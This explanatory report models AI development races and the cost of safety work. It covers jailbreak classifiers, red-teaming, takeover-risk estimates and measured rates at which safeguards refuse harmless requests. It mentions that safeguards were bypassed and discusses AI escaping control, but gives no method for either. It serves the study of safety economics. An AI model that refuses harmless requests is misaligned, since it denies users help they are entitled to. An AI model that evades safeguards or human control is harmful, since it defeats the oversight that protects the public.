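# Estimating the risk of an AI race from the cost and timing of safety work

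## What a race adds to risk, and the steps for estimating it

An AI race is a competition in which finishing first brings a reward and each competitor chooses its own speed and level of safety. The competitors may be companies or countries, and the reward may be a market, a military advantage or a say over how everyone else uses the technology. Firms race to market with many products, but AI is a special case because some researchers and developers think a sufficiently advanced system could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. That would harm every competitor and billions of people outside the race.

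Longer safety testing delays a model's release, and computing power used for safety research cannot also train the next model. The safety tax is the performance, money or time a developer gives up to adopt a safety measure. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious rival, while many of the harms from a bad release fall on third parties. Their account does not quantify the effect of competition on risk. To do so, an analyst has to estimate how much competition between developers raises the probability of a catastrophe.

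The tools for this come from models of patent races, which economists began to build around 1980. In these models, firms spend on research in the hope of being first to an invention. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) review this work in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Dasgupta and Stiglitz gave each firm a single investment choice and asked how market structure affects the speed of research. Later models let firms watch their rivals' progress and respond, so a firm that fell behind might give up or overtake the leader. Research is harmless in these models, but models of AI races, such as the 2013 model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, add a disaster that one competitor's haste can bring on all of them.

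### Two developers and three months of testing

Suppose that developers A and B have each built a powerful new system. Proper safety tests take three months, and either developer can skip them. Whoever leads the market wins a prize worth 100, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skips the tests, it reaches the market three months before the other and wins with probability 75 percent. The figures are invented, and only their order matters for now.

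| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 4% | 48 | 48 |
| A skips, B tests | 20% | 60 | 20 |
| A tests, B skips | 20% | 20 | 60 |
| Both skip | 33% | 33 | 33 |

Each payoff is 100 times the chance of no catastrophe times the chance of winning. If B tests, A gets 48 by testing and 60 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 20 by testing and 33 by skipping. So A skips whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both skip and get 33 each, when they could have had 48 each by testing. Neither developer has to be reckless or misinformed for this to happen.

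An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. "Both skip" is the only equilibrium here, and a game of this kind is called a prisoner's dilemma. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that the incentive to race can be even stronger when firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain number of firms, all of them race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

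A race can also be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, with each developer doing best by matching the other's choice. Suppose skipping is more dangerous, so that the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent when one developer skips and 62.5 percent when both do. If the rival tests, skipping yields 45 and testing yields 48. If the rival skips, testing yields 15 and skipping yields about 19. There are now two equilibria, one in which both test and one in which both skip.

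*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely a superintelligent system must be to be unsafe before the choice of whether to build it stops being a prisoner's dilemma. Let W be the value of winning with a safe system, D the size of the loss if the system is unsafe, and p the probability that it is unsafe. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. Building while the other side holds off yields (1 − p)W − pD, which is below zero once p exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if D is nine times W, and 50 percent if they are equal. Above it, an agreement not to build can hold without punishment, provided each side can be sure the other will comply. The argument is sound, but W, D and p are each side's own estimates. A developer that puts p at 1 percent may still be in a prisoner's dilemma when a rival that puts it at 20 percent is not.

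The example also depends heavily on the 75 percent figure. Contest sensitivity is how strongly the chance of winning depends on being ahead. It ranges from zero, where a lead makes no difference, to very high values, where the first to arrive almost always wins. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an unreviewed working paper, Gan (2026) assumes that every month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by the same factor. With Gan's sensitivity, a one-year lead multiplies the odds by 2.5, but a three-month lead multiplies them by only about 1.25, which gives the early developer a 56 percent chance of beating one rival.

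If the table uses 56 percent instead of 75, both developers choose to test, even though the danger is unchanged. When the rival tests, testing yields 48 and skipping yields about 45. When the rival skips, testing yields about 35 and skipping yields 33. Nobody has measured contest sensitivity for AI. Gan chose the value at which three laboratories would put half of their computing power into capability research, a share that the paper assumes. The value is therefore not evidence that real laboratories race that hard.

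### Race-added risk and its benchmarks

Race-added risk is the probability of catastrophe under racing minus the probability under a benchmark, which must be stated for the term to have meaning. In the table above, race-added risk is 29 percentage points if the benchmark is that both developers test. If the benchmark is instead that A is the only developer, A tests because it has no competitor to lose to. Only one system then exists, the chance of catastrophe is about 2 percent, and race-added risk is 31 points. In the more dangerous version of the game, with joint testing as the benchmark, race-added risk is either 58.5 points or zero, depending on which equilibrium the developers reach.

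The choice can matter far more than that. Gan considers three laboratories during a takeoff period, the time from AI that automates AI coding to AI that surpasses top experts in almost every field. If they race, the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. The common rule that is best for the laboratories jointly lowers it to about 6 percent, so race-added risk is 69 percentage points. If the rule can delay arrival by at most twelve months, the probability is 47 percent and race-added risk is 28 points. The scenario is illustrative. Gan takes the 75 percent from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and no one has measured any of the quantities behind it. The race is identical in both calculations and only the rule differs, so quoting the 69 points without the rule leaves out essential information.

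A single developer is the most obvious benchmark, since it has no rivals. But removing the rivals also removes their systems, so the comparison mixes the effect of haste with the effect of having fewer dangerous systems. Gan avoids this by dividing the danger by the number of laboratories, so that three laboratories working at a given pace are together as dangerous as one working at that pace. This isolates the effect of incentives, but the division is a convention and does not estimate how much danger another laboratory would actually add.

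The other defect is that a monopolist may not be as careful as the public would want. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model firms that decide when to deploy a system that may prove unsafe. They find that a monopolist's incentives match society's only if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of its customers' benefit to its own profit. If a firm would pay for a tenth of the harm and keeps half of the benefit, the first ratio is nine and the second is one, so the firm is too eager to deploy even without a competitor.

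The coordinated benchmark is the outcome if all the competitors had to follow one rule chosen for their joint benefit. It is the best available comparison for measuring what competition adds, because it keeps the same developers and technology and removes only the gain from beating one another. But it leaves out everyone who is not a competitor. Gan's common rule, for instance, gives no weight to customers' gains from better AI or to losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. Where those outside losses are large, even the common rule will allow more danger than the public would accept, so race-added risk measured against it will understate how far the race is from what the public would choose.

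Competition also doesn't always make firms hurry. Choi and colleagues find that firms sometimes deploy earlier than would maximize their joint profit, and sometimes later. Firms wait too long when they can learn from a rival's deployment whether the technology is safe and would rather the rival go first. A race could then reduce risk, so an estimate should allow race-added risk to be negative.

A social optimum takes into account everyone's interests, including those of users, bystanders and, on some views, future generations. Ideally, a government would compare a race with this optimum. But finding it requires deciding how much weight to give each interest and how much to discount later benefits relative to earlier ones. Two analysts who agree about all the technology can still disagree about the optimum because one cares more about people not yet born. A government that found the optimum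 would still need a way to get self-interested developers to adopt it.

### Hazard rates and probabilities

A catastrophe probability covers a whole period, but danger changes from month to month as systems become more capable and safety research advances. Models therefore work with a hazard rate, the chance per month that catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of catastrophe over the period is

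P = 1 − e^(−H).

The formula follows from multiplying chances of survival. If the period is divided into short intervals, the chance of surviving each one is one minus the hazard rate times the interval's length, and the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of these chances. As the intervals get shorter, the product approaches e^(−H), and P is one minus that limit. Gan uses this rule, as do Fudenberg and Koh, and so do economists who study extinction risk in general.

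If the hazard rate is 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. P is slightly lower than H because the catastrophe can happen only once. H can also be calculated from P, using H = −ln(1 − P). If P is 75 percent, the chance of survival is one quarter, so H is ln 4, or about 1.39. Spread evenly over 18 months, that would be a hazard rate of 7.7 percent a month.

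For the same reason, probabilities from successive periods can't simply be added. Suppose each of three years carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, given that the world has survived to the start of that year. The chance of surviving all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, so the probability of catastrophe is about 78 percent, not the 120 percent that addition would give. Cumulative hazards can be added, and at 0.51 per year they total 1.53, which the formula converts to the same 78 percent.

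Hazards also add across developers if each system is a separate source of danger. The percentages in the first table come from these sums. A tested system contributes a hazard of about 0.02 and an untested one about 0.20, so one of each gives a total hazard of 0.22, or a 20 percent risk, and two untested systems give 0.40, or 33 percent.

The curve also means that the same cut in hazard lowers the probability by less when the probability is higher. Cutting H by 0.1 lowers a probability of 75 percent by 2.6 percentage points and a probability of 25 percent by almost 8. An estimate of what a safety measure achieves should therefore give the change in H as well as the change in percentage points.

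An analyst who is uncertain about H has to convert each possible hazard into a probability before averaging. For example, if the analyst thinks H is equally likely to be 0.1 or 2, the two probabilities are about 10 and 86 percent, and their average is 48 percent. Averaging the hazards first and then applying the formula gives 65 percent, which is too high.

### State hazard, step hazard and the effect of delay

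Whether going slower lowers H depends on the kind of danger. State hazard builds up every month that a system of a given capability exists. Each advance in capability adds step hazard, however long the advance takes, for example when a developer trains a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and illustrates state risk with asteroids, since one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of the book, Bostrom judged the state risk of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it.

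A race involves both state hazard and step hazard. A laboratory that slows down spends more months with each dangerous system, so state hazard has longer to build up, while the step hazard of the advances still to come stays the same if nothing else changes. Delay can reduce the total risk only because safety research continues in the meantime and lowers both kinds of hazard at every later level of capability. In Gan's model, if safety research produces no new knowledge, an extra month always adds danger, and racing laboratories would not slow down at all, nor would a common rule require them to.

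A pause in capability work lowers the total risk only if the safety research done during it removes more hazard than the pause adds. Suppose that today's systems carry a state hazard of 1 percent a month, that the advances still to come carry a cumulative hazard of 0.20, and that developers stop capability work for six months while continuing safety research. The pause adds at most 6 × 0.01 = 0.06. If the research cuts the hazard ahead by a third, the new total is 0.06 + 0.13 = 0.19, slightly less than the original 0.20. If it cuts the hazard ahead by only a tenth, the total is 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.24, and the pause has made a catastrophe more likely.

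The value of a month is the cut in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay, and it can be negative. Roughly, it is positive if the fraction by which a month's research shrinks the hazard ahead, multiplied by that hazard, exceeds the state hazard of the month. Here the fraction would have to exceed 0.01/0.20, or 5 percent. Fudenberg and Koh also include the risk of waiting, but model it differently. In their model, existing systems that have advanced beyond the state of safety keep generating risk during a pause until safety catches up.

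Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue for speed. If the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, faster growth shortens the time spent at each level and can never raise the total risk. They find that speed has an ambiguous effect on step hazard, the risk that comes from the advances themselves. For example, if each risky experiment carries a fixed danger, doing all of them sooner doesn't change the total risk. A later abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), describes the risk-minimizing rate of technological growth as typically positive, so zero growth is not automatically a safe benchmark.

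But the result for state hazard concerns an acceleration of every technology at once, including safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that it can fail when only some technologies speed up, as happens in a race that moves effort from safety to capability. Their argument is a reason to count state hazard properly, but it does little to justify a developer in skipping its tests.

### The steps of an estimate

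An estimate of race-added risk starts with the choice of benchmark and then goes through six steps.

1. Measure the safety tax. The result should include a figure in months wherever possible, because months are what a rival can use to overtake.

2. Estimate the danger and the lead. The danger is the cumulative hazard along the path a laboratory follows when nothing makes it slow down, together with its division into state and step hazard and the amount by which safety research lowers it. The lead is the number of months by which the front competitor is ahead, and so the delay it can afford. Most of these inputs are expert judgements, and the estimate should label them as such.

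3. Choose a model of how competitors behave. They may decide once and for all, like A and B above, or watch each other and respond. The contest sensitivity and the number of competitors enter here. The same danger and the same lead can produce a race in one model and restraint in another.

4. Add the safety investment schedule, meaning how much safety work each competitor does at each date or level of capability. Work done before a dangerous system exists protects against everything that comes later. Work done afterwards can reduce only the hazard that remains.

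5. Calculate. Find the equilibrium, add up the hazard along the path that it implies, and convert H into a probability. Do the same for the benchmark and subtract one probability from the other. If there is more than one equilibrium, report a result for each.

6. Test the result by changing the inputs, starting with those that rest on the least evidence. When Gan replaces the 75 percent probability at full speed with 25 percent and refits the model, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21.

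## Measuring what safety costs a developer

The first step of an estimate is to measure the safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) follows the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in defining it as the extra cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that isn't. A developer usually builds only one of these systems, so an analyst has to work out what the other would have cost and whether anyone would have bought it.

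A useful figure therefore specifies the safety measure, the less safe alternative, the unit of cost and the safety gained. The unit may be compute, waiting time for users, refused harmless requests, benchmark points, staff, money or months. "Safety filters cost 1 percent" specifies the measure but leaves out the alternative, the safety gained and what the 1 percent is a percentage of.

Older papers call the same cost an alignment tax. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of it and found that training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions. The survey defines the tax as an inevitable loss of performance, which is a poor definition for an estimate because it assumes that every safety measure reduces performance.

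Safety costs also differ in how often they recur. Research into a new kind of filter has a one-off cost, F. Each new model needs its own safety training and testing, which costs M, and running the filter costs u per customer request. A developer that releases n models and answers q requests therefore pays F + nM + qu. In a race, M usually matters most, because it falls due just before a release, when a rival may be about to overtake. The total cost of running the filter grows with sales, so revenue can often cover it. If a developer publishes its research, its rivals get the method without paying any of F.

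### The running cost of safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads users' prompts and a model's answers, and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. The AI company Anthropic has published costs for several versions of the classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks of its Claude models. Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse, such as instructions for making a biological weapon.

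*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first version of Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, which added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent.

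A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. The first was the earlier approach, in which one classifier reads prompts and another reads answers. The second used a single "exchange classifier" that reads each answer together with its prompt, and so catches code words that look harmless on their own. It worked better but used 50 percent more compute. To reduce compute, the third design screened every exchange with a lightweight classifier and sent only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more compute. The fourth used a linear probe for the screening. The probe applies a simple formula to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. It sent about 5.5 percent of traffic for further checking.

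| Design | Compute, relative to the earlier approach | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attacks | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimates that the final design adds roughly 1 percent to the compute needed to run the model. The running cost therefore fell more than twentyfold in about a year, and an analyst who kept using the earlier figure of 23.7 percent in a race model would have greatly overestimated it. The paper has 29 authors, and their work was a one-off cost of reducing the cost per request.

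Refusals fell by only about a third across the four designs. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from the original 0.38 percent to 0.05 percent, but the original figure came from a small sample and may have been mostly noise.

The evidence on how much safety improved is also limited. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attacks on the earlier approach and one in 198,000 attacks on the final design. If the final design were no safer than the earlier approach, they would have expected to find 3.7, and they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time.

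The inconvenience to users can also jump with the next model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it judged could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It set the classifiers to redirect many probably harmless requests, including almost all questions about biology, to a less capable Claude model. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions and covers several subjects, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.05 percent of requests, but these safeguards clearly inconvenienced users more. By August a rewritten classifier had cut the number of biology requests redirected by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

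### The effect of safety training on reasoning

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which can make them worse at other tasks. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They trained one, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with either short refusals or refusals that follow a long chain of reasoning. They then measured its accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks and the share of 1,000 harmful test questions that it answered harmfully.

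| Version of the model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With short refusals added | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| With long refusals added | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The safety training took only ten to fifteen minutes on eight chips, but the short refusals reduced the model's accuracy by almost half, so counting only the compute would greatly understate what the developer lost. The model then reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training. A developer would have done better to keep the older model, unless the developer needed to reduce harmful answers to nearly zero.

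The short refusals lowered accuracy by 0.52 points for each point by which harmful answers fell, and the long ones lowered it by 0.24. But the long refusals left about half of the harmful answers, and removing more might have lowered accuracy much more per point. On another model, LIMO-32B, the long refusals lowered accuracy on a science benchmark by 8 points, while the share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

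The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the method. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage comes from training a model on text unlike its own. They had a smaller model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before they trained it on them. Training on the original short refusals lowered its accuracy from 57.8 to 18.5 percent. Training on the rewritten ones lowered it only to 48.7 percent, but the safety score was 96.3 instead of 99.5. On a different set of examples, the safety score was 98.4 either way, and rewriting reduced the loss of accuracy from 37 points to 16.

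Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the tax altogether. They define it as

T = max(J₀ − J₁, 0),

where J₀ and J₁ are the model's average reasoning scores before and after safety training. Their method trains a model on safety and reasoning together. When a safety update would push the model in a direction that lowers its reasoning score, they remove that part of the update. A model with 14 billion parameters went from an average of 73.35 to 73.84, so by this definition its tax was zero.

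That is real progress, but it doesn't show that the safety measure left performance intact. One of the five benchmarks is a mathematics exam with 30 questions, where one more correct answer raises the average by 0.67 points, more than the whole gain. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by 3 points. The model also received extra reasoning training, so it should be compared with a model that received only that training, which might have scored even higher. Finally, the formula turns every gain into zero, but an estimate should keep the sign of the change so that it can register a safety measure that improves performance.

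Safety training can also barely change one measure while making another much worse. Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model lost less than a point of reasoning accuracy, but it refused 48 percent of harmless questions that superficially resemble harmful ones, up from 5 percent. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered this to 22 percent, and the safety score fell from 99 to 96. Most customers rarely ask such questions, so they would see a far lower refusal rate, but a nurse or a security engineer might ask them often.

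These experiments mostly used small open models and added the safety training briefly at the end. A large developer can mix it into much longer training. When Sun and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, its knowledge score fell only from 86.6 to 85.3. The 31-point loss that Huang and colleagues found came from one crude method, so using it to model a race between leading laboratories would be a mistake.

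### Testing before release

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, takes staff and sometimes calendar time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on their final design. At 40 hours a week, that is about 43 weeks of work for one person, or a little over four weeks for ten people.

The compute for such tests can be cheap by comparison. Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write. If each of the 198,000 attacks made the model write 10,000 tokens, all the attacks together would cost about $100,000 at that price.

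Before the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours within a few weeks attacking the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch by moving people from other teams. Their previous work presumably slowed down, and a safety budget would not include that delay.

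The hours spent on testing can exceed the delay they cause, because testers can work in parallel and some can start before the model is finished. Testing delays a release only if the model would otherwise have been ready, and it may not delay the next model, because researchers can keep training it while the tests run. A late release hurts a developer that is racing for customers, but the same tests may not slow one that is racing to build the most capable system for internal use.

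In a rare estimate of delay, Anthropic said that holding Fable 5 back until its safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". It chose instead to launch with crude safeguards and block more harmless questions. Safety work can thus either delay a launch by months or leave customers unhappy, and an analyst who looked only at the launch date would miss the effect on customers. Adding the avoided delay to the blocked questions would count the burden twice.

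### Safety that pays for itself

Some safety work makes a product easier to sell. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and very safe. Where buyers insist on safety, the tax is zero or negative. It is also close to zero when a known solution costs almost nothing to apply.

Anthropic's experience with its Fable 5 model provides some evidence that weak safeguards can cost an AI developer sales. Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone for 19 days. It argued that the method exposed nothing dangerous, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked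 the method in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. One episode can't show how often this will happen, but it shows that doubts about safeguards can be expensive even when the developer considers them unfounded.

Anthropic therefore could not realistically have put Fable 5 on general sale without safeguards. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Comparing Fable 5's revenue with what Mythos 5 would have earned on general sale would measure the tax against a product that nobody could have sold for long. Anthropic's realistic alternatives were to launch later or to launch to a few partners, and compared with either, the safeguards probably earned it money.

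But customers pay only for safety that benefits them and that they can observe. A hospital will pay more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. It gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger build a weapon, and it can't tell whether the model has a one in a thousand chance of escaping human control. A developer recovers the cost of protecting third parties only if something such as a regulator or the threat of a lawsuit makes neglect expensive. Dangers to third parties matter most for race-added risk. Developers will do the profitable safety work even while racing, so an estimate should include that work in both the race and the benchmark.

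### Safety tax functions

The tax also changes as systems become more capable. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) suggests drawing it as a curve that shows how much investment in safety would avert the danger at each level of capability. He measures safety and capability by the same inputs, such as dollars or months of researchers' time, so a 10 percent tax means spending $10 on safety for every $100 on capability.

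The shape of the curve depends on the problem. Fire-resistant materials protect buildings of almost any size, so the tax falls towards zero once engineers have found them. Computer security constantly needs new work, because each change in the technology opens new ways to attack systems. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for a typical technology to peak somewhere in the middle, because weak systems need little safety work and a mature technology needs no more safety research. He guesses that the peak for AI comes when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. He allows that a technology could have several peaks, or none above its final level.

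More investment can always lower the risk further, so a complete safety tax function gives the cost of every level of safety at every level of capability. The model of Jensen and colleagues implies one. Let Xₛ be the compute that a developer spends on safety, p the performance of its system and s the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so that s = 49 means a 2 percent chance of disaster. They assume that

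s = A Xₛ^α p^(−θ).

Here A is a constant, α is how strongly safety responds to compute, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Solving for the cost gives

Xₛ = (s p^θ / A)^(1/α).

In the model, performance is proportional to the compute spent on it raised to the power β. For a fixed level of safety, doubling performance multiplies the compute needed for safety by 2^(θ/α). In one example, α and β are both 0.5, so doubling performance takes four times as much performance compute, and how the tax changes depends on θ.

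| θ | Safety compute needed when performance doubles | Safety compute per unit of performance compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls to a quarter |
| 0.5 | 2 times | halves |
| 1 | 4 times | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 8 times | doubles |

Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, and Jensen and colleagues note that there is far less research on how safety scales with compute than on how performance does.

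In a race, the slope of the function matters more than its average, because a developer about to release a system has to decide whether to do one more month of testing, and the average cost of the earlier months is irrelevant to that decision. In the earlier example of developers A and B, three months of tests cut a system's hazard from 0.20 to 0.02. Suppose that A can stop early and that the first month of tests removes most of the danger. B does all three months, and a one-year lead multiplies the odds of winning by 2.5, as Gan assumes. The hazards are again invented. As before, A's payoff is 100 times the chance of no catastrophe times its chance of winning. If A skips all the tests, the two systems' hazards add up to 0.22, and its payoff is 100 × e^(−0.22) × 0.557, or 44.7.

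| Months that A tests | Hazard from A's system | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 50% | 48.0 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 52% | 49.4 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 54% | 50.2 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 56% | 44.7 |

If A has to choose between running all of the tests and none, it runs them all, as in the earlier version with a 56 percent chance of winning. But the third month of testing removes only 0.01 of hazard, compared with an average of 0.06 a month, and if A can stop early, it does best to stop after one month. An analyst who knew only the average would wrongly predict that A finishes the tests.

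How the amount of safety work changes as capability grows matters too. Suppose that a technology needs 100 researcher-months of safety work spread over ten advances, and that the leader has ten safety researchers and begins each advance two months ahead of its rival. If every advance needs 10 researcher-months, the work takes one month each time and the leader stays in front. If nine advances need 2 researcher-months each and the tenth needs 82, the average is the same, but the tenth takes more than eight months, and a rival that skips the work can overtake. Starting the work early would help, but Cotton-Barratt points out that some safety work may be possible only once a certain capability exists.

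### Converting compute into months

A compute overhead delays a developer if it takes compute away from building the next model. Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute, uses half to answer customers and half for research, and needs 12 months to build its next model. It then adds a classifier with the 23.7 percent overhead of 2025 and keeps all its customers. Answering them now takes 50 × 1.237 = 61.85 percent of its compute, which leaves 38.15 percent for research. If progress is proportional to research compute, the next model takes 12 × 50/38.15 = 15.7 months, a delay of 3.7 months. With the 1 percent overhead of 2026, the delay is less than four days.

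These results depend on the assumptions as much as on the overhead.

| Assumptions | Delay with 23.7% overhead | Delay with 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Half of compute serves customers, and compute limits all research | 3.7 months | 4 days |
| The same, but compute limits only 40% of the 12 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 days |
| One fifth of compute serves customers, and compute limits all research | 0.8 months | 1 day |
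| The developer can rent the extra compute | none | none |

In the last case the tax adds expense but no delay, so it gives a rival no time to catch up. The expense still matters to a developer that is short of money.

An analyst can convert a benchmark loss into a delay by dividing it by the usual rate of progress. If a developer's models gain half a point a month on a knowledge test, the 1.3 points that DeepSeek-R1 lost would equal about 2.6 months of progress on that test. The conversion fails near the top of a benchmark, where scores hardly move, and it is not very informative if customers don't care about the skill being tested.

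Delays from different safety measures add up only if the work has to happen in sequence. If engineers need two months to retrain a classifier and testers need three months with the model, the release is three months late when they work at the same time and five months late when the testers can't begin until the new classifier is ready.

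## Estimating the danger, the lead and the present safety effort

A developer can measure much of its own safety tax, but it has to estimate the danger, the lead and the productivity of safety research mostly by judgement. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that no scientific method can determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, so anyone who gives a number is guessing. A guess is useful in an estimate only if it comes with the event, period and conditions it applies to, because guesses that seem to conflict often describe different things.

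### The danger at full speed

Gan's 75 percent comes from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals for regulating American AI companies. In the example, the takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. A safety-case regime lowers this to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Under such a regime, outside assessors estimate the risk each company's work creates, and the government sets a limit that no company may exceed. The example has three frontier companies, each creating an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month.

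The monthly figure fits the 40 percent only if the takeoff still lasts 18 months. A 40 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or about 0.95 percent a month for each of three companies over 18 months. But a regime that slows development would probably lengthen the takeoff. If it lasted 30 months and each of the three companies created a risk of 1 percent a month, the total risk would be about 59 percent.

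The group offers these numbers as an illustration and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. A takeover is also hard to define. It might count as complete when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, or only when a billion people are dead. The first definition is easier to meet, so an expert who has it in mind should give a higher probability.

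The same group has also related the danger to political will. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A summary of the scenario by the company Timewell lists the alternatives as sabotaging China (Plan B), spending some of the lead on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) or halting indefinitely (Plan S). In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even under Plan A. Together with the August example, this estimate gives a rough relation between time and risk.

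| What governments do | Extra time | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and companies go at full speed | none | 75% |
| The US regulates its own companies and stays ahead of China | up to about a year | about 40% |
| The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | about a decade | about 15% |

These three guesses come from one team, so their agreement is not independent support. "Total catastrophe" may also include disasters other than an AI takeover. The fall from 75 to 15 percent isn't the effect of time alone, because a government willing to secure an extra decade would also take other measures. Plan A, for example, requires companies to publish their research. The team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

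### Forecasts and surveys

Other people give much lower figures. Samotsvety (2022), a group of forecasters with strong records on other questions, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 percent. The eleven members who took part gave answers ranging from 3 to 91.5 percent. Before joining, five of them had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Those five had a combined forecast of 14 percent.

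The method of combining forecasts affects the result. Samotsvety dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For example, forecasts of 10 and 50 percent correspond to odds of 1/9 and 1. The geometric mean of those odds is 1/3, which gives a combined forecast of 25 percent, while a simple average would give 30 percent. Samotsvety's forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they don't reflect what people have since learned about how quickly AI is advancing.

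The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. In one question, it asked for the probability that future advances in AI cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey used four questions about such outcomes, and the median answer to one of them was 10 percent.

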